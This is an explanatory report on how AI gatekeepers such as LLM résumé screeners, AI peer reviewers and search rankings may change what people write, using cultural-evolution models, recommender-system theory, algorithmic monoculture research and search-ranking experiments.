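# How AI Gatekeepers May Change What Human Writers, Researchers and Artists Produce

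## What is an AI gatekeeper, and how can it shape work it did not write?

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system whose ranking, score, citation, summary or flag affects whether a person's work reaches an audience or helps them get a job or funding. Examples include search tools that pick which web pages to cite and software that reads job applications before a recruiter does. A gatekeeper may change what people write without writing any of it, because others see and copy the work that gets through, and people who expect an AI to read their work can adjust it beforehand.

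Suppose two people with the same skills and years of experience apply for the same post, one with a résumé in short bullet points and the other with a résumé in paragraphs. The employer scores both with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can write, summarise and evaluate text, and interviews only the higher scorer. Ideally the two would tie. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how far LLMs depart from that ideal. They invented 102 candidates across 17 occupations and wrote each one up in five ways: plain bullets, a padded version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text garbled as if by file conversion. An automatic check removed versions that changed the candidate's qualifications. Six models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers then compared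 the scores in pairs. When both résumés in a pair moved from bullets to another format, the verdict on who was better changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, put the stronger candidate first 78.1% of the time but still changed 29.6% of its verdicts.

The candidates were artificial and the models small, so commercial screening products may do better. A changed verdict also shows only that format affects the score, not that any one format is consistently favoured. If a screener favoured bullets in one pair and paragraphs in the next at random, applicants could learn nothing from its choices. A gatekeeper pushes writing in a particular direction only if it exerts a selection pressure, meaning a consistent difference in success between variants. The favoured variants then become more common if people copy or keep them.

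AI systems now act as gatekeepers in many settings. AI search tools choose which pages to cite in their answers. Employers increasingly screen candidates with AI, a use that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, according to *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026). In peer review, the AAAI-26 conference on AI ran a pilot that produced AI reviews for less than a dollar a paper, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has piloted an algorithm that picks out immature grant proposals before peer review. López-Verdeguer and Carbonell Cortés describe that pilot and review how publishers automate parts of their own selection. AI detectors, which estimate whether an AI wrote a text, can also act as gatekeepers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) documents cases in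 which detectors flagged reviews that people had written and only polished with AI.

### Human gatekeepers and AI gatekeepers

Sociologists called people gatekeepers long before anyone applied the word to software. In *Cultural Mediators and Gatekeepers* (2015), Janssen and Verboord use "gatekeeping" for judgments about whether to admit a person or a work into a cultural field. Publishers, museum curators and record-company talent scouts make these judgments, usually for some mix of commercial, political, moral and aesthetic reasons.

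Besides accepting or rejecting manuscripts, editors seek out authors and rework manuscripts with them. Critics can't measure quality directly, so they rely on the publisher's reputation, earlier reviews and the conventions of the genre, which makes their judgments more alike. But Janssen and Verboord point out that critics gain prestige partly by dissenting, though their institutions limit how far they can go. Recruiters can turn against a style once it becomes common. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States. Several had come to distrust résumés that match the job advertisement too well, and one called this kind of polish a "yellow flag".

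An LLM gatekeeper has no reputation to gain by disagreeing with others. Unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions, it also applies the same learned associations to the thousandth polished résumé as to the first. *Prestige over merit* (2025) contrasts human editors, who weigh conflicting reviews in context and are accountable for the result, with LLM reviewers, which rely on statistical patterns in texts that already encode academic hierarchies. This contrast has limits, because human reviewers favour prestige too. In a randomised trial that the paper cites, double-blind review lowered acceptance rates for authors from top institutions. Reach is probably the more important difference for writers as a whole, since a single model can assess work for thousands of employers or journals and no single editor can.

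### Deciding and advising

Officially, few AI gatekeepers make the final decision. A system decides when its output is final and no person reviews the case, as when software rejects an application that no recruiter opens. It advises when a person receives its score or summary and then chooses. Engineers have related terms for the human's role, which *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) sets out for recruiting. A human in the loop takes part in every decision, a human on the loop supervises and steps in when needed, and with a human out of the loop the system runs alone.

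Institutions mostly describe their AI systems as advisers. In March 2026, DORA, an organisation that works on research assessment, held meetings with more than 40 representatives of funding bodies. Most funders reported that they prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several said they use it for administrative jobs such as matching applications to assessors. In hiring, however, 21% of companies reject applicants without human review, according to a 2024 industry survey.

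But advice can work much like a decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés, then chose three candidates to interview. In most rounds they also saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI but had been set by the researchers. Without recommendations, or with even-handed ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the supposed AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The study shows that a person who makes the final choice may correct very little of the bias in the advice. The 90% figure does not carry over directly to a model's bias about prose style, because the bias here was racial and nobody's job depended on the outcome.

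Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiters, whose accounts illustrate how this happens at work. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, whom she could "almost blindly" send on to interview. She still felt in control because the bot did only what she told it. Others had AI draft the job criteria, interview questions and scoring rubrics, or summarise interviews whose full transcripts hardly anyone opened. All the recruiters had volunteered and already used generative AI, so the interviews cannot show how common such habits are.

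A system's official role is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a gatekeeper. A better test is to hold the work fixed, change the AI's output, and see whether the outcome changes. An AI adviser whose advice people nearly always follow passes this test, as does a summariser whose readers act on the summary without reading the original. A scoring tool that everyone ignores fails it. Software that matches grant applications to assessors is a borderline case, because it chooses who scores each proposal but doesn't score any itself.

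### Variation, selection and transmission

A gatekeeper's taste directly affects only works that already exist. Cultural evolution can help explain how it could also affect later works. The term refers to change in how common ideas, styles and practices are as people vary, copy and choose among them. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gives three conditions for cultural evolution, which are variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that people differ in their ideas and behaviour. Transmission means that ideas and behaviour pass from person to person through teaching, imitation or other social learning. Selection means that some variants are more likely to spread than others, for instance because they are more useful or carry more prestige.

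Hiring can meet all three conditions. Applicants write résumés in different styles, they learn from templates and from friends who found work, and some styles may win more interviews. The process needs all three. If every résumé looked the same, the screener could not favor one style over another. If applicants never learned which résumés had succeeded, and never reused their own successful ones, the screener's preference for certain styles would affect who got hired this year but would not change next year's résumés.

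The parallel with biology is loose. People copy inexactly and can learn from anyone, not only their parents. Vallinder and Hughes also note that intelligent agents often do the selecting and designing on purpose. A writer, unlike a gene, can guess what the environment will reward.

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this framework to AI. It defines machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines" and argues that machines now act on all three processes. Game-playing programs and image generators produce new variants, chatbots pass knowledge on, and search rankings and recommender systems select what people see. The paper observes that recommender systems add no new cultural traits but affect which traits survive and spread. AI gatekeepers also act mainly through selection. The paper notes in passing that content creators "anticipate what will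 receive the widest distribution", so selection by machines also affects what people choose to make.

Later work makes larger claims but adds little measurement. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call AI "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture" and warn, as a question for research, that algorithms which keep reinforcing the same traits may homogenize culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) predicts that AI will introduce new evolutionary dynamics as well as speed up the old ones. That may be right, but it also cites an argument by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, and those have sorted human work for centuries.

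### Four routes from AI to human work

An AI gatekeeper can change human work through selection among finished works and through anticipatory adaptation, in which people shape their work to suit the judge they expect. AI can also change human work without judging it, when people write with AI help or imitate AI text they have read. These are the main rival explanations if human texts come to look more like the texts machines favour.

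Selection among finished works changes which texts get through, but not the texts themselves. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of peer review, three LLM reviewers compared papers by people with matched papers by LLMs, and the human papers won only 19% to 29% of the comparisons. Two human annotators then each judged the 15 pairs in which the LLM reviewers had most strongly favoured the LLM's paper. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the LLM's in 33.3%. That is only 30 judgments, on pairs chosen because they were extreme, but the method is the right one. When AI and human judges choose from the same unaltered works, any difference between their winners comes from selection.

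Anticipatory adaptation happens earlier, when a creator changes the work to suit what she believes, rightly or wrongly, the gatekeeper wants. An applicant might copy the exact wording of a job advertisement into a résumé she writes herself, because she has heard that software looks for matching terms. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes the same incentive in science. It cites an estimate that 7–15% of reviews at most of the conferences and journals studied show AI use beyond grammar correction, and argues that authors who suspect an LLM reviewer have reason to optimise their papers for one. The habit is not new, as Janssen and Verboord report that people in the music industry rework songs according to what they predict the next gatekeeper in the chain will think. Researchers could test for anticipation by telling one group of writers that an AI will read their work and another that a person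 will, while giving neither group access to AI tools. Any consistent difference between the groups' texts would come from what the writers believed about their reader, even if no AI read the work.

An AI tool that helps someone write puts its own habits into the text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people who wrote with an LLM converged in style, even when their models came from different companies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined 61,565 public Python submissions to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, from 2019 to mid-2026. Its results suggest that common AI tools may standardise how people express and assemble their solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they pursue. Kaggle ranks entries by how well their predictions score, so an AI judge's taste in code is unlikely to have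 caused any such standardisation. If AI help causes a change, the change should appear among people who use the tool, whoever judges their work, and should fade when they work without it.

People can go on imitating an AI when they are no longer using it and no AI is judging their work. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the quality of professional players' decisions rose sharply, having barely improved since 1950, as Brinkmann and colleagues recount. Professionals cannot consult a program during a game, and no AI grades the style of their moves. Imitation does not explain all of the change, because players also began to make moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier humans, so learning from a machine can also add variety. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reproduced the process in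 the laboratory with chains of five generations, each with eight members. In 15 of the 30 chains, three members of the first generation were machines. People learned strategies that humans seldom find for themselves and kept passing them down after the machines were gone. A change in people's work is a sign of imitation if it tracks what they have read or watched and persists when they work unaided and no AI will judge the result.

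Styles also change without machines. *Technohybridism* (2026) starts from the linguist Rudi Keller's account of language change as an invisible-hand process, in which many deliberate acts of communication add up to a change nobody intended. The paper treats separating machine-caused change from ordinary change as a problem in its own right. A before-and-after comparison of published texts cannot separate them on its own, because all four routes and ordinary drift would produce similar changes in the texts.

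The routes can also combine. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that applicants paste the job description into an AI tool and ask it to fix their résumé to match. If they do so because they expect software to screen them, this is anticipatory adaptation carried out with AI help. An experiment could separate the two by telling writers to expect either a human or an AI reader, and giving only some writers in each group an AI tool. If writing shifts without the tool, and only among those expecting an AI reader, the writers are adapting to the gatekeeper on their own. If the shift comes with the tool whichever reader people expect, the tool is enough to explain it. And if people with the tool use it more when they expect an AI reader, the gatekeeper is changing their work by leading them to use AI.

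## When does a gatekeeper's preference narrow what a whole population makes?

A gatekeeper's taste for one style can leave a field much as it was, or the style can end up in nearly everything people make. The outcome depends partly on what gets through and partly on what the next writers do with it. The Price equation, which George Price derived while working on kin selection in biology, keeps these two stages apart:

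w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z measures some trait of a work, such as how closely it follows a certain style, and w is the work's fitness, meaning the number of later works it influences. A bar marks an average, so the left side is the change in the average trait from one round to the next, multiplied by average fitness. The covariance is the part due to selection, meaning whose work people copy, and it is positive when works with more of the trait influence more later works. The last term is the part due to what people alter in copying. It is the average difference between works and their later copies, weighted by how often people copy each work.

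The same trend can come from which works people choose to copy or from how they change them in copying. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each newcomer learning from five earlier singers. In one version, simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose singers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In a third, complicated songs attracted more learners because they carried prestige, but the learners simplified them so much that songs still became simpler. The three curves look almost identical, even though selection favoured simplicity only in the first version. A rise in the style an AI judge likes is therefore weak evidence that the judge's selection caused it.

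The second term covers what the anthropologist Dan Sperber and others call cultural attraction. People seldom copy exactly, and if they alter what they copy in similar ways, their versions converge on certain types, called attractors. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake in her own notes, restoring the usual spelling without copying it. Circumstances can also cause attraction. Fishermen imagine how a hook will work on the local fish before they make it, and a writer who imagines how an AI will score her page does something similar. Such anticipatory adaptation belongs in the second term, as do the tendencies that an AI writing tool brings to a text.

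Scholars disagree about how to distinguish selection from attraction. Claidière and colleagues count selection as a special case of attraction, while Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, treats them as separate dynamics. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, combines both in hybrid explanations. Whatever it is called, the distinction is useful for studying AI gatekeepers because it suggests what to measure. A researcher can compare all submissions with the accepted ones to see what was selected, then compare the accepted ones with the next round's submissions to see what changed afterwards. The second comparison would also require knowing which works each writer had learned from.

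### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of works have a style the gatekeeper favours, and that it accepts 30% of these works and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 works, it accepts 60 of the 200 with the style and 160 of the 800 without it. Works with the style then make up 60 of the 220 accepted, or 27.3%. In the equation, dividing the covariance of 0.016 by the average acceptance rate of 0.22 gives this rise of 7.3 percentage points.

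If each new cohort copies the accepted works, the style's share starts the next round at 27.3%. The odds of the style, meaning the number of works with it for each work without it, start at 0.25 and grow 1.5-fold every round, because the gatekeeper accepts 30% of works with the style and 20% of works without it. The style's share reaches about 65% after five rounds and 94% after ten.

However, a judge that favours a rare style makes a field more varied for a while. The chance that two works picked at random differ in style starts at 32% and rises to 50% when the two styles are equally common. It drops below 32% only in the seventh round, once the favoured style has passed 80%.

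The Price equation itself predicts nothing beyond one round, since the covariance may be different in the next. Running the example for ten rounds takes several further assumptions:

- Works have one style or the other, and style has no link to anything else that affects acceptance.
- The gatekeeper's acceptance rates stay the same, and every gatekeeper has the same ones.
- Newcomers copy accepted works at random, see none of the rejected ones, and copy the style exactly.
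- Adopting the style costs nothing.
- Nobody introduces a new style, and there are enough works for chance to even out.

Most of these do not hold in real fields. The example also leaves out anticipation, which could make the style spread faster. If one in eleven writers without the style adopted it because they expected the gatekeeper to like it, its share would rise from 20% to 27.3% in one round without any selection.

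### What keeps a mixture

The assumption that acceptance rates stay constant matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the gatekeeper accepts a style less often as it spreads, at a rate of 30% minus 0.2 times the style's share. At a share of 20%, the gatekeeper accepts 26% of works in the style. At a share of one half, it accepts 20%, the same as for other works. Above one half, it accepts the style less often than other works, and the style's share falls. Starting from 20%, the share reaches about 40% after five rounds and 47% after ten, and it settles at one half. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and the kind that favours whatever is rare can preserve a mixture indefinitely.

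Recruiters who distrust overly polished résumés behave somewhat like this, but an LLM that scores each text on its own does not. Something outside the model might still provide the correction. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines a freight market in which LLM agents make the choices, and prices, capacities and ratings respond. The agents' initial consensus was as extreme as earlier theory would predict, but whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions. Such limits are probably weaker in writing, because a popular haulier can run out of trucks, while any number of people can use a popular way of opening an essay.

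Rewarding difference may not be enough to produce it if the parties are LLMs. The freight paper cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which LLMs playing coordination games kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded divergence, while human players diverged. Those LLMs were players rather than judges, so the result is only weak evidence of how a judge told to reward novelty would behave.

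### Creators who compete for an audience

Creators can also converge without copying anyone, if each separately works out what will win. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) recounts Harold Hotelling's classic example from 1929, in which two restaurants choose locations on a street where customers are evenly spread, and both end up in the middle. In later models, researchers replace the street with a recommendation algorithm to study when creators will spread out instead.

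*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) describes each user by a vector, a list of numbers that might stand for how much she likes comedy, drama and so on. Each work has a similar vector. The platform predicts how much a user will value a work by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, then shows her the work with the highest total. The direction of a work's vector is its genre, and the magnitude is its quality. Every producer makes one work and earns the number of users who see it minus the cost of making it. That cost is the magnitude raised to a power β, which is at least 1, so a higher β means costs rise more steeply with quality.

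Suppose one user cares only about comedy and another only about drama. A work that gives one of them a value of 1 costs 1, so two specialised works cost 2 together. A single work that gives both users a value of 1 has magnitude √2 and costs 2 to the power β/2. The blend is therefore cheaper if β is below 2 and more expensive if β is above 2. The paper proves that 2 is also the threshold when producers compete and reach an equilibrium, where no producer could gain by changing only its own strategy. Below the threshold, all producers choose the same genre and differ only in quality. Above it, they spread over infinitely many blends of comedy and drama.

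For two equally large groups of users whose tastes lie at an angle θ, the threshold is 2/(1 − cos θ). It is 4 at 60 degrees and grows without limit as the tastes converge. It does not depend on the number of producers. If all users have identical tastes, an equilibrium with a single genre exists however steep the costs are. This case most resembles a single AI gatekeeper that everybody must get past, because creators then have one taste to satisfy no matter how much readers' tastes vary.

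Jagadeesan and colleagues also applied the model to 100,000 film ratings by 943 users of the MovieLens site. Their estimates of the threshold generally fell as they used more dimensions to describe taste, which made specialisation more likely. When there was a single genre, it emphasised the dimensions that were easier to produce. If a judge rewards both polish and original reporting, writers in such a model would emphasise polish, assuming it is easier to produce.

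*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the cost of quality and varies the algorithm instead. In its "exposure games", all works have the same magnitude and creators choose only a direction. A setting called temperature controls how strictly the algorithm follows its own scores. At zero, each consumer sees only the top-scoring work. As the temperature rises, lower-scoring works get more of the exposure. Platforms may want this kind of exploration to learn how people respond to works the algorithm would otherwise neglect.

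In this model, exploration, which increases with temperature, discourages unusual work. At a high enough temperature, it is very nearly an equilibrium for every creator to aim at the average consumer. A creator who serves a niche perfectly gains little, because the algorithm keeps showing that niche other people's work. Fitting a consumer's taste a little better still gives a creator a slight advantage with that consumer, and the total across all consumers is largest for work aimed at the average. At low temperatures, a niche reliably sees the work made for it, so creators seek out niches and defend them. When the researchers ran the game with tastes estimated from MovieLens and the music site LastFM, creators already bunched together at the highest of the three temperatures.

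Hron and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes creators are rational, know everything relevant, have equal skill and control exactly how the algorithm represents their work. At low temperatures, there may be no stable outcome, and creators may keep repositioning endlessly. The finding also depends on consumers having different tastes. With one gatekeeper and one taste, that taste is also the average, so changing the temperature would not give creators a reason to diversify.

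Randomness does less harm in the model by Yao and colleagues, where it comes from users choosing somewhat unpredictably from a list of K recommendations. Creators earn in proportion to user satisfaction, whereas in the other two models they earn by exposure. Competition can still lead every creator to serve sports fans and abandon a smaller group of travel enthusiasts. But it can reduce total user satisfaction by only a small share, and the upper bound on that share shrinks towards zero as the list grows, at the slow rate of 1/log K. This is only partly reassuring about variety, because total satisfaction can be high while a small group gets nothing.

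These models show which way a change in costs or algorithms would push, but their thresholds were not measured on any real platform. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on recommender systems and found that it has mostly been aimed at anticipating or controlling the systems' effects on society. They saw room for more work that monitors how real users and algorithms affect each other.

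### Many gatekeepers with one algorithm

Several gatekeepers with different tastes would give creators a reason to differ. But the gatekeepers might all rely on the same or similar algorithms, which is known as algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can do harm even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces.

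In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same list, so mistakes in that ranking can affect both hires. A human evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently for the second firm.

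The proof varies the algorithm's accuracy. Suppose a firm's rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm were only as accurate as a human, the firm would prefer its own evaluator, who would take a fresh look at the candidates. If it were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. But whichever it uses, it would do better if its rival's ranking were less accurate, because the rival would leave good candidates behind more often. So at this accuracy, both firms would gain if both went back to human evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, and both still end up worse off than if both used humans. The result holds under two conditions on the rankings, which several standard models of noisy ranking satisfy.

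The damage may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and sources of advice, and proves that the firms' free choices achieve at least half of the best possible total. The proof requires that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A judge with a strong preference for a style unrelated to merit could violate this condition for some pairs, and the guarantee weakens as violations grow.

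Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics make too much of monoculture (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They also consider whether a single algorithm encourages gaming, meaning effort that raises a score without raising merit. Gaming one measure raises that score a lot and leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises every score a little, so gaming is most rewarding when there is only one score. But a candidate facing many algorithms can still pick one firm and game its algorithm. Averaging the scores from many algorithms might discourage gaming better than either arrangement, provided that real improvement raises the average more than gaming does. They give more weight to another objection, that a single algorithm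 tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate and explores new ones too little.

Their defence concerns who gets hired and how good the choices are. It is less reassuring about what applicants write, because the same number of jobs can be filled even as applicants' résumés grow more alike every year. An averaged score is also a single target, so it would preserve variety only if very different works could score equally well on it.

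Evidence from hiring suggests that shared algorithms lead employers to the same decisions about applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million applications by 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. Some of them may have been weak candidates for every post, and the figure does not isolate the effect of writing style. Decisions may still be correlated when employers buy from different vendors. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extend the idea of monoculture to separate systems that share training data or models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when LLMs err, they tend to err in the same way.

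### Sharing an assistant

A shared AI can also make texts more alike without judging any of them. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who repeatedly take suggestions from an LLM. Each writer's style is a set of frequencies for features such as word choices and sentence constructions. At every step, the writer moves part of the way towards a mixture of her preferred style and the LLM's. The LLM's weight in that mixture is the writer's conformity.

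If everyone uses the same unchanging assistant with a conformity of 0.8, the difference between any two authors settles at 20% of the difference between their preferred styles. Retraining the assistant on what the authors write changes the style they gather around, but not how close together they are. Personalised assistants, which learn partly from their own author and partly from everyone, keep authors further apart. A third of the original difference remains when the two sources are weighted equally, and all of it remains when each assistant learns only from its own author. In simulations with 100 authors, the paper's measure of diversity rose from about 0.057 with no personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation.

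The paper then lets authors choose how far to conform. Conforming makes their prose easier to read but less their own, and each author also values standing out from the others. How distinctive an author looks depends partly on how differently the others write. Authors ignore how their own conformity makes others less distinctive, so they conform more than is best for the group, and an author who refuses to adapt is also worse off.

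This model describes assistance and has not yet been fitted to data on real writers. In the Price equation, an assistant acts through the second term because it alters texts as people write them. A judge acts first through the covariance term, and affects the second term only if writers anticipate its judgments. A remedy for one may therefore do little about the other. A personalised assistant can help a writer keep her own voice, but that voice may still count against her if the work goes to a single gatekeeper with fixed preferences.

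### What narrowing depends on

Changing one assumption of the worked example at a time shows roughly how much each condition matters. In all the cases below, the favoured style starts at 20%.

| Change to the example | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No change | 94% |
| Half the gatekeepers accept both styles at 20% | 70% |
| Half the gatekeepers have the opposite preference | 20% |
| Acceptance is 22% against 20%, instead of 30% against 20% | 39% |
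| Half the newcomers copy from all submissions, accepted or not | 66% |
| One in ten who copy a work in the style fail to reproduce it | 62% |
| Acceptance falls as the style spreads | 47% |

Whether a preference narrows what a population makes depends most on how much gatekeepers agree. Opposite preferences cancel out if works reach gatekeepers at random, but two separate styles may flourish if writers can choose their gatekeeper. Researchers need to measure how much real LLM gatekeepers agree. The strength of a preference mainly affects how quickly the work narrows, so a weak but constant preference could still come to dominate a field after enough rounds of selection, though this is less likely if gatekeepers or fashions change first.

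Copying depends on what newcomers can see. Published articles are public, so the next authors can learn from them. Job applicants rarely see successful résumés and may rely on rumours about what the software scores highly. Rumours can also move a whole population, even towards a style that the gatekeeper does not favour.

The effort of adapting limits both imitation and anticipation. In the example, the favoured style raises the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, so adopting it is worthwhile only if the effort is less than a tenth of the value of acceptance. An easy AI rewrite could bring many more writers under that limit. The competition models add the difficulty of pleasing several tastes at once. When that difficulty rises steeply, creators specialise, provided there are several tastes to serve.

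Of the changes in the table, only a reward for novelty makes the favoured style less attractive because it has spread. That reward has to come from a gatekeeper that compares works with one another, or from readers who can still find works the gatekeeper did not select.

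## How did creators respond to search engines and platform algorithms?

Search engines, social media feeds and essay-scoring software sorted people's work for years before LLMs did. Creators' responses to them are a useful guide to how people might respond to AI gatekeepers, but it is often hard to tell what caused a change. A recipe blogger might break her page into questions to rank higher on Google, because readers find questions easy to scan, or because other recipe blogs already do it. Experiments provide the clearest evidence because researchers can change the ranking and keep everything else the same.

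### Ranking competitions

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, had 52 students compete to write the top-ranked text for search queries such as "used car parts". Each student worked on three of the 31 queries, competing against four or five others on each. They started from a sample text and could submit up to 150 words. After each of the eight rounds, they saw the competing texts in ranked order and could revise their own. High rankings earned extra exam credit. The students did not know how the ranking program worked, but the researchers had warned them that it would penalise low-quality texts.

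The researchers tracked texts that lost at least four times in a row and then came first. On features such as how many of the query's words they contained, these texts gradually became more like the earlier winners, whether their values had started higher or lower. The winners' features hardly changed. Copying the last winner makes sense when the rules are secret, because that text is the clearest evidence of what the rules reward. It also made the next winner predictable. For rounds in which the lead changed hands, a statistical model given only how each text had changed and how similar it was to the last winner correctly sorted 87.8% of texts into winners and losers, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every text would lose.

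Part of this convergence could come from how the researchers chose the texts, since they followed only texts that lost at first and later won. If the ranking program keeps favoring the same features, later winners will resemble earlier ones even if everyone revises at random. The competition also had no control group.

The texts became less useful as well. As the rounds went on, fewer texts answered the query in the view of at least four of their five judges. Some of the decline came from a rule that rewarded students for departing from the sample, which led them to add irrelevant material. But after the researchers raised the credit for high rankings in the fifth round, more texts repeated the query's words unnaturally often, despite a penalty for doing so.

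*Driving the Herd* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2021) added the missing control group. In the experiment, 100 students competed for bonus course marks in 240 competitions of five rounds each. Each competition had two students, who also competed against texts from the 2017 experiment that they believed live rivals had written. The ranking worked normally in 30 competitions. In others, the researchers put their own text first, regardless of the score the program gave it.

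The students imitated the planted texts even when these were bad models. When the planted texts averaged only 30 words, against roughly 130 for the samples the students had started from, the students' own texts shrank sharply over four rounds. When the planted texts missed the point of the query, the students' texts became much less relevant. For "barbados", for example, the searcher wanted the island's history, but the top text was about pirates. Other planted texts avoided the query's words altogether, for instance by calling Barbados "Bimshire". The students began to remove those words from their own texts too, even though they were studying information retrieval and knew that search engines look for the words in a query. All three changes were significantly larger than in the normal competitions.

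In the last round or two, the students reversed some of these changes and began to put the query's words back. The program was still scoring their texts in the usual way, so imitating the planted text did not help them. People therefore adapt to what they think is winning, and a mistaken belief can change their writing until feedback corrects it.

The researchers also steered the students without planting a text. In 60 competitions, they scored texts by how closely the vocabulary matched five documents on one sub-topic, such as the Barbados flag, and used a second sub-topic, such as tourism, for comparison. The students didn't know this, but texts with more of the rewarded vocabulary kept coming first, and the students' wording moved towards the rewarded sub-topic, further than it did when a planted text served as the model. People who judged the texts' relevance found no significant difference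 between the two sub-topics, so the students may have adopted the rewarded sub-topic's vocabulary without writing much more about it.

These competitions are the best evidence that a ranking can cause people to change what they write. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is outside a classroom, because the texts were short, nobody read them for their own sake, and a high rank was the only thing to gain.

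Later competitions also suggest that convergence depends on the task. In *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024), 84 students wrote for three versions of each query at once, over ten rounds. Losing texts again became more like the winning ones, but each text came to use a wider range of words, whereas texts in the 2017 competition, written for a single query, had become more repetitive. Students could use generative AI tools in half of the competitions, and their texts were less similar to the previous round's texts than those of students who worked unaided. The AI users may still have copied winners, since 24 of the 44 prompts that students shared included a winning text. The similarity measure compares words, so an AI could have lowered it by rewording the same content.

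### Web pages

Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing web pages so that search engines rank them higher. In the 1990s, some site owners filled their pages with popular search terms in the same colour as the background, which search engines could read but visitors could not see. Today's techniques are mostly legitimate. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO.

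One study tracked search results for product reviews for a year, repeatedly collecting the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones". Higher-ranked pages were, on average, longer, more repetitive and easier to read. They also had more affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something. Pages with such links made up 29% of Google's results and 42% of Bing's, but only 2.35% of a large collection of popular web pages. When the researchers ran the same queries on that collection with a simple search engine built for research, 18% of the results had affiliate links. Much of the gap therefore arises because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews often carry these links.

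Some of the correlations with rank reach 0.99, but each is based on just 20 points, one for the average page at each rank, and the researchers warn that the correlations cannot be used to predict where any one page will rank. The correlations also do not show that authors changed their writing for Google. A search engine may pick out pages that were already like this, or sites that earn commissions may have more money to spend on everything that raises a page's rank. Over the year, the vocabulary of the results became less varied on all three search engines, but this could be because new pages replaced old ones or because the old ones changed.

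Journalism can help explain why creators changed their work. Mia Sato interviewed people who write for the web for *How Google perfected the web* (*The Verge*, 2024). Sean Bromilow, a Canadian food writer, added questions such as "Are cucamelons a GMO?" to a page about cucamelons "in direct response" to the box of related questions that Google shows with its results. He also uses the American spelling "savory" because more people search for it. Valerie Stimac Bailey redesigned her blogs after Google started to score how pages load and respond, and all eight of her current sites look nearly identical. Such cases are good evidence of cause because the writers say what they changed and why, but they don't show how many others did the same.

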